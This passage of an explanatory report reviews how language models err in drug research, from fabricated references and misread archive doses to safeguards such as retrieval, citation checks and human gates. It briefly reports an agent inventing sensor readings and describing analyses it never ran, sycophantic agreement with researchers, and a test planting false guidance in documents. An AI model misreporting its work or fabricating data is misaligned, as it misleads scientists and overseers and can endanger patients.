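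Different designs can also be equally good. Wang and colleagues examined the open-ended answers of one of their trained models and found six that did not match the real trial, but only one of the six differed in a clinically important way.

The opposite problem is that a model can match a protocol because it saw that protocol in training. Trial registries are public, so their records are probably in the training data of most large models. Jin and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing trials published or registered after GPT-4-Turbo's training data ended. But a trial with results published in 2024 would normally have entered a registry years earlier, and the researchers concede that earlier material could have affected their results. TrialDesignBench is less exposed because a model that reproduced the original design from its training data would often give an outdated answer.

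Expert reviewers who don't know which design came from a model can give credit for a good choice that differs from the original. Jin and colleagues used such reviewers for their ten registered trials and found that GPT-4's designs compared well with the real ones. But they had only two reviewers, neither a statistician, and used a three-point scale.

### A misremembered effect and a trial that is too small

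The number of patients a trial needs depends on how large an effect the team expects. Researchers often express the effect as a standardised effect, d, the difference between the averages of the two arms divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. If a drug improves a symptom score by 5 points and the standard deviation is 10, d = 0.5.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the standard sample-size formula for a single group. With two equal arms, the number needed in each arm is:

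n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²/d²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5 per cent significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. Power is the chance that the trial will detect the effect if it is real.

Suppose a team asks a model what effect a similar drug had. The model misremembers the trial and answers 0.5. The formula gives 2 × 2.8²/0.5², or 63 patients per arm, so the team enrols 126 people. In fact the drug improves the score by only 3 points, so d is 0.3 and the team needed 175 patients per arm. The power of the trial it ran is:

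Φ(d√(n/2) − 1.96) = Φ(0.3 × √31.5 − 1.96) ≈ 0.39

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The trial has a 39 per cent chance of detecting the benefit, so the company will probably conclude that a useful drug doesn't work. The 126 volunteers will have accepted the risks of an experimental treatment for a trial that was likely to fail.

A positive result would be misleading too. With 63 patients per arm, a difference is significant only if the observed effect is at least about 0.35, so any positive result would overstate the true effect of 0.3. If the company published that result, it could mislead the next team that used it to plan a trial.

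Somebody has to find the earlier trial and read the effect it reported, because checking the arithmetic would not catch the mistake. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) reports that PowerGPT, a language model connected to statistical software, raised the accuracy of sample-size estimates to 94.1 per cent, from 55.4 per cent in the comparison group. Such a system would still correctly calculate 63 from the wrong effect. Even an accurately reported effect may be too high, because the literature is biased towards positive results.

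None of these studies reports a real trial that was harmed by a model's design error. They mostly compared models' answers with existing documents, and none enrolled patients on a design that a model had produced for the test. Harm would be hard to recognise, because a trial that was too small looks much like a trial of a drug that doesn't work, and a protocol need not record that a model supplied the expected effect. Markey and colleagues say they have already used their system on recent trials, where it cut the time needed to produce documents by 25 to 50 per cent or more and human experts still reviewed every document.

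## Fabricated references and failures seen in use

Researchers set up nearly all the tests described so far, so those tests can't show which errors survive when people use LLMs for their own work. Published papers provide some evidence, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

### References that match no paper

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and three preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review.

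The researchers looked for one kind of fabrication, a title that belongs to no real work. A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases, finding matches for 95.1 per cent. GPT-4o-mini then removed references that were probably not academic, leaving 2.33 per cent unmatched. Correcting badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54 per cent. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the rest, and accepted a reference if they found a matching record or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

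The remaining references still included formatting mistakes and obscure but real works. To estimate how many were fabricated, Zhao and colleagues used the years before LLMs were common as a baseline. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, so they counted only the excess over that level as hallucinated. For example, if 1 per cent of references were unmatched before and 1.3 per cent are now, the estimated rate is 0.3 per cent. This method can't identify any single reference as fake, and it assumes that ordinary errors have not become more common.

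| Collection | Main subjects | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The rates began to rise most steeply in mid-2024 and were highest in the social sciences and computer science. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in these four collections contained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

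LLMs are the likely cause, because hallucinated references were more common in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers that showed more of these signs. Most affected papers contained a few unmatched references among many real ones, so a reader who checked a handful could easily miss them.

The real people named as authors in hallucinated arXiv references tended to be prominent, with 68.8 per cent more publications than those named in comparable real references. A familiar name could make an invented paper more convincing to a specialist, though the researchers did not test this.

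These rates are much lower than those in raw LLM output. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which 19.9 to 91.4 per cent of LLM-generated references were hallucinated. Scientists find many of their references without LLMs and presumably discard some of the hallucinated ones. The rate in published papers therefore depends on how scientists use LLMs and check their output, as well as on how often the models hallucinate.

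### The audit in *The Lancet*

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who had searched nearly 2.5 million PubMed Central papers for fabricated references. They used AI to distinguish fabrications from harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). One in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

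The share of affected papers therefore rose about tenfold. News outlets reported an increase of more than twelvefold, which seems to refer to the fabricated references rather than the papers containing them. Fabricated references remain rare. The Decoder reports that the team found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive in August 2025 was 0.27 per cent, or about one in 370. The *Lancet* figure covers just over three years, including the period before the steep rise, but this can't explain such a large gap. The choice of references probably explains much of it. According to HealthDay (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number the database gives each paper, and excluded the other 23 per cent. An invented paper has no identifier, so they probably excluded many fabricated references.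 Their count is therefore likely to be much too low, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate could include some ordinary errors.

Not every fabricated reference comes from an LLM. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* quotes the letter, which lists other possible sources, including deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake research papers for sale.

### Peer review and arXiv's penalty

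Peer review seems to remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained in them. Moderators at arXiv reject a disproportionate number of papers with hallucinated references, but an estimated 78.8 per cent of the references get through.

In May 2026, arXiv announced that it will ban authors for a year if their paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output, according to FlowingData (2026). 404 Media reports that such evidence includes hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model, such as a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will also impose a condition on the authors' later submissions. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section,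 wrote that authors are responsible for everything in their papers, however they produced it.

Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The rule also doesn't apply to bioRxiv or journals, where much of the biology behind drug research appears.

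Strict enforcement would still leave real papers cited for claims they do not support. Aaron Tay, a librarian, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent papers but still miscite real ones.

### How a fabricated reference can return

Suppose a chatbot invents a paper reporting that blocking protein X reduced lung scarring in mice, and a scientist cites it in a review. Google Scholar creates an entry for the invented paper from the review's reference list. A second scientist searches for the title, takes the entry as proof that the paper exists, and cites it in her own review. A developer later trains a model on both reviews, and the model learns the false title as it would learn a real one.

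Researchers have observed only part of this loop. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references pass from preprints into journals. They also found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations in other papers. The overlap doesn't prove that one author copied another, because the same model could have given both the same invented title.

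Fabricated references in open-access papers could end up in language models, because developers often train models on these papers. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether any model had learned a fabricated reference this way.

Copying would also make fabrications harder to count. The researchers accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so they could miss an invented reference that had spread widely.

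### AstraZeneca's ChatInvent

Fabricated references are visible because papers are public, but most drug research happens inside companies, which seldom describe their models' mistakes in detail. A partial exception is AstraZeneca, whose agent system ChatInvent helps scientists design molecules and plan how to make them. *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* lists errors that He, Lai and colleagues (2026) met while developing the system.

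The agent sometimes tried to solve chemistry problems itself instead of running the chemistry software. It also altered file locations. A supervisor agent truncated long SMILES strings when it passed work to other agents, an error much like the copying errors in the DrugCoding comparison.

The developers fixed many of these problems with stricter instructions, some in capital letters. They also let some agents read the user's original request, so the supervisor no longer had to retype the molecule. Other errors disappeared when they changed models, but each change required at least a week of adjusting and testing the prompts. The paper describes versions that ran on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

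In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) later tested the open-source version of ChatInvent on 70 questions. They compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements with those of five experts, then used Gemini to judge the answers. ChatInvent ran the right tools for 90 per cent of the questions, but only 43 per cent of its answers were complete. It often generated the requested molecules but did not name the file containing them. Gemini was stricter than the experts about completeness, so the 43 per cent may be somewhat low.

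Another problem was harder to notice than a missing file. Some questions in a different set contained impossible or vague conditions, such as a request for molecules similar to the cancer drug Tagrisso but without any side effects. ChatInvent often explained why it could not complete a request, but it usually ignored such conditions. A chemist who didn't notice could assume that the proposed molecules met them.

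These were the researchers' own questions and LLM-written variations on them, because they had no representative sample of real users' requests. ChatInvent lets users rate and comment on each answer, and it logs the feedback. These logs would be better evidence of failures in use, but neither paper reports what they contain.

### DiscoVerse and Roche's archives

*From Archives to Decisions* (Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoVerse, the Swiss drug company Roche's system of GPT-4.1 agents, which answers questions from the company's archives and links each answer to its sources. Roche tested it on 15,762 documents about 180 molecules, written over more than four decades. Company scientists compared its answers to seven questions with the original documents.

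Precision is the share of the system's positive findings that were correct. Recall is the share of all true findings that the system identified.

| Question about the molecule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| First dose in humans | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| How humans received it | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Highest dose in early trials | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Highest dose with severe side effects | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Effective dose | 0.71 | 1.00 |
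| Treatment schedule | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Margin of safety | 0.81 | 1.00 |

When DiscoVerse reported an effective dose, it was wrong 29 per cent of the time. Its recall was nearly perfect, partly because of how the scientists scored errors. If the archive contained the right dose and the system reported a wrong one, they generally counted a false finding instead of a missed one. If the archive recorded a dose for 100 molecules and the system got 80 right and 20 wrong, its recall under this scoring would be 80/(80 + 0), or 1, although it found only 80 of the 100 doses. High recall here mostly means that DiscoVerse nearly always reported something, right or wrong, when the information existed.

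Many errors confused animal data with human data or plans with events. For one molecule, DiscoVerse gave a monkey dose as the first human dose. For another, it reported a planned dose as one that volunteers had received. Zheng and colleagues say that the false findings were failures to understand context, not hallucinations. However, one of their examples is a side effect that was not in the source, and they label it a hallucination. A monkey dose reported as a human dose is also unsupported by its source, so it fits the broad definition of hallucination.

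The researchers recommend that experts verify the answers and argue that, in safety work, missing a finding is worse than having an extra one to review. That is reasonable if someone reviews the extra findings. A team that trusted the monkey dose could choose a dangerous starting dose for a similar drug.

### The FDA's assistant Elsa

Regulators also use LLMs. The FDA launched Elsa, an assistant for its staff, on 2 June 2025. Two days later, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found it accurate and others said it gave wrong answers. That month, agency officials said they had taken critical steps to ensure that Elsa did not hallucinate (Regulatory Focus, 2025).

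On 23 July, CNN published a different account. Three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real research, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." Futurism reports that another said the extra vigilance wasted time.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. According to Gizmodo, he also accepted that Elsa, like other LLMs, could "potentially hallucinate". An agency spokesman said CNN had mischaracterised the information it received from the FDA.

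According to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, Makary added that most staff were using Elsa to organise their work, for example by finding studies and summarising meetings. This is only partly reassuring, because an assistant that invents studies is most misleading when staff use it to find them.

Employees also complained that Elsa lacked access to documents they needed for drug reviews. The FDA has since connected it to the agency's own data, so the complaints may not apply to the current version. CNN's sources gave no error rate, and the accounts do not name any drug whose review was affected by an invented study.

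### Tracing an error to a drug programme

None of these papers and news reports describes a drug programme that failed because of a model's error. This is weak evidence that no such programme exists, since companies have little reason to publicise one. Accounts of smaller mistakes occasionally appear, such as PharmaVoice's article about the chemistry agent.

The public evidence is also selective. AstraZeneca and Roche employees evaluated their own companies' systems, and companies with worse results may be less willing to publish them. The complaints about Elsa have the opposite bias, because employees satisfied with a tool seldom contact journalists.

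Counts of fabricated references are more systematic, but they show little about how those references affect decisions. Both audits would count an invented paper once, whether it supported a passing remark in an introduction or was the main reason for choosing a target.

Even a company with full access to its own records might struggle to trace a failure to a model. Zheng and colleagues also asked DiscoVerse why Roche had abandoned each molecule, but they could not score the answers across the whole collection because the original project leaders had left, some documents were missing, and often nobody had written down the real reasons.

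## Tests of technical safeguards

A company may never learn which failures began with a model's mistake, so it has good reason to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them. Developers have proposed many ways to do this, but researchers have tested few of them. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) covers 21 of the 2,051 records found in a search of four databases. Only five of the 21 were empirical studies, and the rest were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces.

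None of the five studies was about drug discovery. The closest compared eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems, and another was about software that helps students learn. The count understates research on safeguards in general, because Heydari and Alavi excluded 16 papers with unsuitable settings, mostly outside medicine, and 19 that did not focus directly on hallucinations or fabricated output. Such a search would also miss much of the work on sycophancy. Still, a drug company that wants evidence for a safeguard will usually have to rely on research from another field.

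### Retrieval and citation checks

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies facts that a model may lack. A search program finds documents that match the question and gives them to the model, which bases its answer on them and cites them. One of the five studies tested a urology system with retrieval on only 150 questions. The system gave better answers than a baseline model in 88.5 per cent of cases, and Llama3-8B with retrieval outperformed the much larger Llama3.3-70B without it. The system also refused to give an unsupported answer about "Aadhises", a made-up disease.

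Tools that cite only what they have retrieved rarely invent papers. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a retrieval tool for doctors, gave in its answers to 150 prompts, and they confirmed no fabrications. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations but classified 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated.

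Language models can still invent references when asked for too many. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in lists of up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh entry in a list. Nine of them came from a request for 22 articles on a new, broad topic.

A reference that exists may still not support the claim it is cited for, and Lotan and colleagues did not test whether OpenEvidence's references did. That needs a different check from finding out whether a paper exists, which a program can do by searching for the title. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how the *Lancet* audit did this with PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The program labelled a reference fabricated if the paper was in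 none of them, and an error if the paper existed but the identifier was wrong. Its precision was 91 per cent, so a journal that rejected papers based only on the program's results would sometimes wrongly accuse an author.

Most citation errors by newer models are wrong identifiers. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a preprint by R. Shin, J.-M. Lee and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems with 11.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's, 29.2 per cent of Claude's and 29.6 per cent of Gemini's. In 77 per cent of the errors, the PubMed identifier belonged to a different article, while only 0.6 per cent were pure fabrications.

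The researchers then tested chain-of-verification, in which a language model writes separate questions to check a draft and answers each one. Among 270 references that experts had already judged, the method found 60 of the 62 faulty ones. Its specificity of 98.6 per cent implies about three false alarms among the other 208. The result is strong but covers only cardiology.

Yesil Science describes the wrong identifiers as cases where a model cited real papers for claims those papers never made. The figures don't show that, because a model could name a relevant paper and attach the wrong identifier to it. Ordinary software could also catch a wrong identifier by fetching its record and comparing the title there with the one in the reference.

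Some systems try to repair bad references as well as find them. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI systems that write medical research papers, and between 2.9 and 36.8 per cent of their citations were hallucinated. Adding a step that verified and repaired citations improved the best system's references, according to a review of the preprint on PREreview. However, if the program replaces an invented paper with a real one on the same topic, the model's claim is no better supported, and the reader loses the clearest sign that something was wrong.

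Checking whether a paper supports a claim requires finding the relevant passage and comparing the two. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* reports that a Stanford-led team did this in 2025 and found that 50 to 90 per cent of LLM responses were not fully supported by their sources. The models were of GPT-4o's generation. The measure is strict because a response fails if even one statement is unsupported. If each of ten statements in a response has a 90 per cent chance of being supported, the response has only a 35 per cent chance (0.9^10) of passing.

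*Claim-Level Transparency Analysis of LLM-Generated Diagnostic Reports* assessed individual claims by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An automated checker classed 2.7 per cent as unsupported and another 30.2 per cent as biologically reasonable but lacking a complete chain of evidence. The larger group is the greater concern for drug research, because a bad drug target usually looks biologically reasonable too.

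A model can also retrieve a false document. In a test described in *Healthcare AI repeats lies* (Becker's Hospital Review), researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, added one fake recommendation to real discharge summaries. Several of the nine models they tested treated false claims of this kind as real medical guidance.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and citation checks work best against hallucination, particularly invented papers. They do little about sycophancy, because a researcher who searches for evidence that protein X causes scarring will mostly retrieve papers that say so. They don't address deceptive output, because an agent can cite every paper correctly and still report an analysis it never ran.

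### Knowledge graphs and ordinary software

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "drug A affects gene B". A program can compare each step of a model's argument with these links. *HypoChainer* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for predictions about new uses of existing drugs. An LLM explains a prediction and drafts a chain of hypotheses, the system matches the chain to entries in the graph, and a scientist revises the steps that fit badly.

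Jiang and colleagues evaluated HypoChainer with a case study and interviews, which don't show how often it catches a false claim. In the case study, a biologist started from a prediction about episodic ataxia type 5, a rare movement disorder. The resulting hypothesis did not fit the predictions for Huntington's disease, so the biologist refined it and then found Huntington's predictions that the first version had missed. This shows how the system can help someone explore, but the refined hypothesis fits partly because the biologist had already seen what it needed to fit.

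A missing link in the graph is also hard to interpret, because the claim may be either false or new. Existing links can be too vague to help. One scientist told the researchers that the genes CYLC1 and DAB1 were both labelled as involved in cell differentiation, although their roles were probably very different.

Ordinary software is more useful when a question has an exact answer. A chemistry program such as RDKit can read a SMILES string and reject it if a ring never closes or a carbon atom has five bonds. It can also convert two strings to a standard form and compare them. "CCO" and "OCC" become the same string because both mean ethanol. Comparing the user's molecule with the one the agent passed to a tool would catch the copying errors in the DrugCoding tests and, if the standard form records stereochemistry, an inverted stereocentre. Checking only that the string is valid would miss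 the inversion, because the mirror image is also a real molecule.

The most direct check on deceptive output is a program that recomputes the numbers in an agent's report, but it has to start from the original data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented vibration readings, and anyone who reran the script behind them could have obtained the same average and concluded that the report was sound. An independent program that opened the original file would have found that it contained no rows.

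Exact checks of this kind still can't show whether the agent addressed the right question. Recomputing the phosphate analysis from TxBench-PP would have confirmed every number, although the answer was in the ubiquitin data. These checks also miss sycophancy, because an answer can be one-sided even when all its molecules are valid and all its numbers are correct.

### Mozi

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined several checks in *Mozi*, a drug-discovery system released in March, and also limited what each agent could do. A supervisor agent sorts requests by difficulty. It answers easy questions directly, gives single-stage tasks to one worker agent, and plans a short series of steps for anything larger. After each step, the supervisor gets another prompt and decides, without a separate critic, whether it has enough information, should continue or should change the plan.

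The workers have different roles, such as searching the literature or running calculations. In normal use, the program removes the tools that a worker's role doesn't require, so a research worker can't start a compute-heavy simulation even if the language model outputs a request for one. This is more reliable than instructing the model not to run one, because it doesn't depend on the model following the instruction.

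In Mozi, longer projects follow fixed workflows for four stages: finding a target, finding hits, expanding the hits into leads, and optimising the leads. Between steps, software checks that the data have the required form, for example that a protein structure has no missing side chains. Mozi also records which agent, tool and settings produced each file. At important decisions, the workflow pauses for a scientist, who can approve the result, reject it, correct a setting or return to an earlier stage.

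The automatic and human gates catch different errors. Cao and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks the wrong isoform at the first stage, which invalidates everything after it. A correctly formatted structure file for the wrong isoform would pass the format check, so catching the error would probably take a scientist who knew which isoform mattered.

The researchers compared Mozi with Biomni, a general biomedical agent, on their own benchmark of 88 tasks. Both ran on the same two open models.

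| Model and type of task | Biomni | Mozi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | 1 of 26 | 2 of 26 |
| Qwen3-30B, classification | 23 of 54 | 25 of 54 |
| Qwen3-30B, error on 8 numerical tasks | 1.433 | 1.420 |
| Qwen3-235B, multiple choice | 4 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| Qwen3-235B, classification | 20 of 54 | 33 of 54 |
| Qwen3-235B, error on 8 numerical tasks | 1.599 | 1.169 |

Mozi did better in every row, but it gave many more correct answers only in classification with the larger model. The numerical error ranges from 0 to 2, and even Mozi's best score is about the same as the error for a prediction nearly four times too high.

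On 28 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, Mozi with DeepSeek-V3.2 answered six correctly and Biomni with Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered five. STELLA and MiroThinker answered four each, and SciMaster and Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search answered three each. Gaps of one or two questions between agents that use different models are weak evidence about the value of Mozi's design.

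Cao and colleagues also ran the whole process for Crohn's disease, Parkinson's disease and sepsis, and each run took 35 to 49 minutes. At a human checkpoint in the Parkinson's run, a scientist overrode the software's choice of binding site on LRRK2, the target, and used a known compound to mark the site instead. Mozi then screened 377,760 compounds. The leads had predicted risks to the heart and liver, so Mozi searched for a safer structure and proposed a new one. In the sepsis run, some molecules crashed the docking software, and the workflow ranked them lower and continued.

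Other agents did worse on the same Parkinson's target. Biomni returned rasagiline, an existing drug, and its docking software failed. BIOS proposed molecules too heavy to enter the brain easily, and K-Dense checked only basic chemical properties. Mozi's two best molecules scored about as well as DNL201, a LRRK2 inhibitor in clinical trials. However, the score was AlphaFold 3's confidence in how the molecule and protein fit together, not a measurement of binding. The researchers say the molecules' safety and efficacy still need testing.

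Cao and colleagues write in their abstract that Mozi's safeguards "completely mitigate error accumulation", but their experiments can't support this. They never ran Mozi without its gates, so nobody knows how many errors the gates stopped. They also list as limitations that agents running on open models still invented tool settings and sometimes kept repeating a failed request. A better test would plant known errors in the first stage, such as a wrong isoform, and count how many reached the end with the gates on and with them off.

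Mozi's records would help someone compare a report with what the agents did, although the researchers did not test this. The design does not address sycophancy directly, and the scientist who approves a target at the gate may be the one who suggested it.

### Repeated answers and second models

Another common safeguard is to ask a model the same question several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested how well this works with 16 open models and eight sets of questions, changing only the form of the prompt, for example by shuffling the answer options.

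On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat got about 35 per cent of questions right whichever version of the prompt it received, but its answers to about 60 per cent of the questions changed between versions. The researchers call this prompt multiplicity. It did not show in the overall score because the model gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

They define self-consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen versions of a prompt produce the same answer, and they count an answer as consistent if that chance is at least 0.8. Suppose a researcher words a question about a drug's target in ten ways, and the model names target A nine times and target B once. Of the 45 possible pairs of answers, 36 match, which gives exactly 0.8, so the answer counts as consistent whether or not A is correct.

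One question concerned a pregnant woman who might have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed, while Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A consistency filter would have rejected Llama3-8B's answer and kept tetracycline.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested four methods for detecting hallucinations from a model's uncertainty, each on three benchmarks. The methods' scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. These results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness, but they agree with the failure of semantic entropy to track fabricated chemistry. The models are old and the questions were all multiple choice, so the percentages may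 not apply to current models writing freely.

The study also found that although RAG reduced errors overall, rewording a question could make the search program fetch a different document, which changed the answer. A company that tests a RAG system with only one wording per question would miss this.

Second-model review has a different model check the output, instead of asking the first model the same question again. It works best if the two models make different mistakes, but there is reason to doubt that they do. Developers train most large models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on other models' output. If that text contains a common error about a protein, both models may learn it. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, were consistent, as one would expect if the models had learned them from the web. They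 did not measure whether different models made the same errors.

Results vary when models review other models' output or their own. In the study of learning software that Heydari and Alavi reviewed, an LLM judge reportedly reduced hallucinations by 70 per cent, but the researchers also identified four kinds of bias in such judges. The Decoder reports that in tests with CiteAudit, an open-source citation checker, commercial models were poor at catching their own reference problems. The success of chain-of-verification in cardiology suggests that models can still review well for some tasks. A reviewer that can look up a record can check an answer against information unaffected by the first model's mistakes, whereas one that answers from memory may only repeat them.

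### Neutral questions and the case against

The simplest safeguard against sycophancy is to leave the researcher's opinion out of the prompt. A program could do this by rewriting "I'm convinced X drives this disease" as "What is the evidence for and against X?" In experiments on user pressure, a supposed expert's wrong suggestion made GPT-5.2 less accurate on medical questions, so omitting the suggestion should avoid that loss. But a question can still imply an opinion without stating it. For example, "Why does X cause scarring?" assumes that X causes scarring.

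A safeguard can go further by asking for the case against an idea. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system that does this when diagnosing faults in machines. The system treats "the pump hums but does not start" as an observation and "I think the valve is faulty" as a guess to be tested. It asks the user whether they have seen a specific finding that would count against its leading explanation. If that explanation is that something is blocking the pump, for example, it asks whether water flows normally once the pump starts.

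The researchers tested the system on 100 solved cases from technical forums and scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. The full system averaged 79.2, compared with 74.0 without the step that argues against the leading explanation. The gain is modest, and they give no margin of error for the version without that step. They also used the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to diagnose the faults, play the user and mark the answers.

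Marozzo and Liò then added a plausible wrong guess by the user to ten cases. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and the system chose the user's wrong explanation twice. They did not test a simpler system on the same ten cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether the safeguard reduced the influence of the user's guess. It is also uncertain what the result implies for drug research, where a question that would distinguish between two drug targets may take months to answer, while a pump's owner can usually say right away whether the motor hums.

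Cautionary instructions can also help when a question contains a false detail. Respan (2026), a software vendor's page, reports that one such prompt cut the share of responses with hallucinations from 65.9 to 44.2 per cent across several models, and from 65 to 7.67 per cent for GPT-5 in a later test. These figures are second-hand and come from medical cases. Reminders also worked well in the experiment on brand and generic drug names, but someone had to know which fact to mention.

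These prompts do not check whether the model's claims are true. A model that argues against a hypothesis can invent a failed experiment as easily as a successful one, so citations need the same checks whether they oppose the hypothesis or support it. A neutral question also would not stop an agent from reporting an analysis it never ran.

### One claim through the checks

Suppose a team is considering gene G as a target for lung disease, and a model writes, "Inhibiting gene G reduces fibrosis (Smith 2021)," where fibrosis means scarring.

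| Check | What it could catch | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the reference | The paper does not exist, or the identifier belongs to another paper | The paper may not support the claim |
| Read the paper | Smith found more G in scarred tissue but never inhibited it | Smith's result may be wrong |
| Look up G in a gene database | Smith used the same short name for a different gene | The right gene may have no effect on fibrosis |
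| Search a knowledge graph | Another study links inhibiting G to more fibrosis | The graph may lack that study or repeat Smith's mistake |
| Recompute the result from Smith's data | The data do not show the reported reduction | The laboratory may have mixed up its samples |
| Reword the question several times | The model names a different gene or paper each time | The model may repeat the same error |
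| Ask a second model for contrary evidence | A later paper found no effect | Both models may share a false belief, or the failures may be unpublished |
| Ask without stating the team's view | The model had exaggerated the evidence to agree with the team | The model may be wrong whoever asks |

The lookups take seconds, so it makes sense to do them first. Reading the paper takes longer but catches errors that no lookup can. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* warns that models sometimes transfer a finding from one organism or clinical setting to another. If Smith inhibited G in the livers of mice, the citation is real and the sentence is nearly accurate, but it omits the species and organ, which a team working on human lungs most needs to know.

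If an agent's output includes a claim that it confirmed the effect in a public dataset, the team also has to check the log to see whether that analysis ran.

Suppose the claim passes every check: Smith's paper exists, it reports that an inhibitor of G reduced scarring by 30 per cent in mice, the data give the same figure, and checks by two models turn up nothing against it. The inhibitor could still have worked by blocking a different protein. Several other laboratories could also have tried the same experiment, failed to get the same result and published nothing.

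The team could test both possibilities by inhibiting G in human lung tissue with two chemically unrelated compounds and, separately, disabling the gene with CRISPR. If all three reduce scarring, G is probably responsible. If Smith's inhibitor reduces scarring but disabling the gene does not, the drug is probably acting on something else, and the team has been considering the wrong target. A clinical trial would be needed to show whether inhibiting G helps patients.

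## Validation rules and human review

Drug regulators have no specific rules for using language models to choose drug targets, so a company can check a model's answer about a gene however it likes. Regulators get involved later, when a company uses a model to produce evidence that a drug is safe, effective or properly made.

### The FDA's draft framework

The main American document is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug companies. It sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible:

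1. Define the question the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, the specific role the model's output plays in answering that question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

Model risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA illustrates both with two hypothetical drugs.

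Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to predict which patients are at low risk and can go home. The decision would be based only on the model's prediction, so the model's influence is high. The consequences of a mistake are also severe, so the model risk is high.

Drug B is an injection, and a model examines images of the vials to check that they contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

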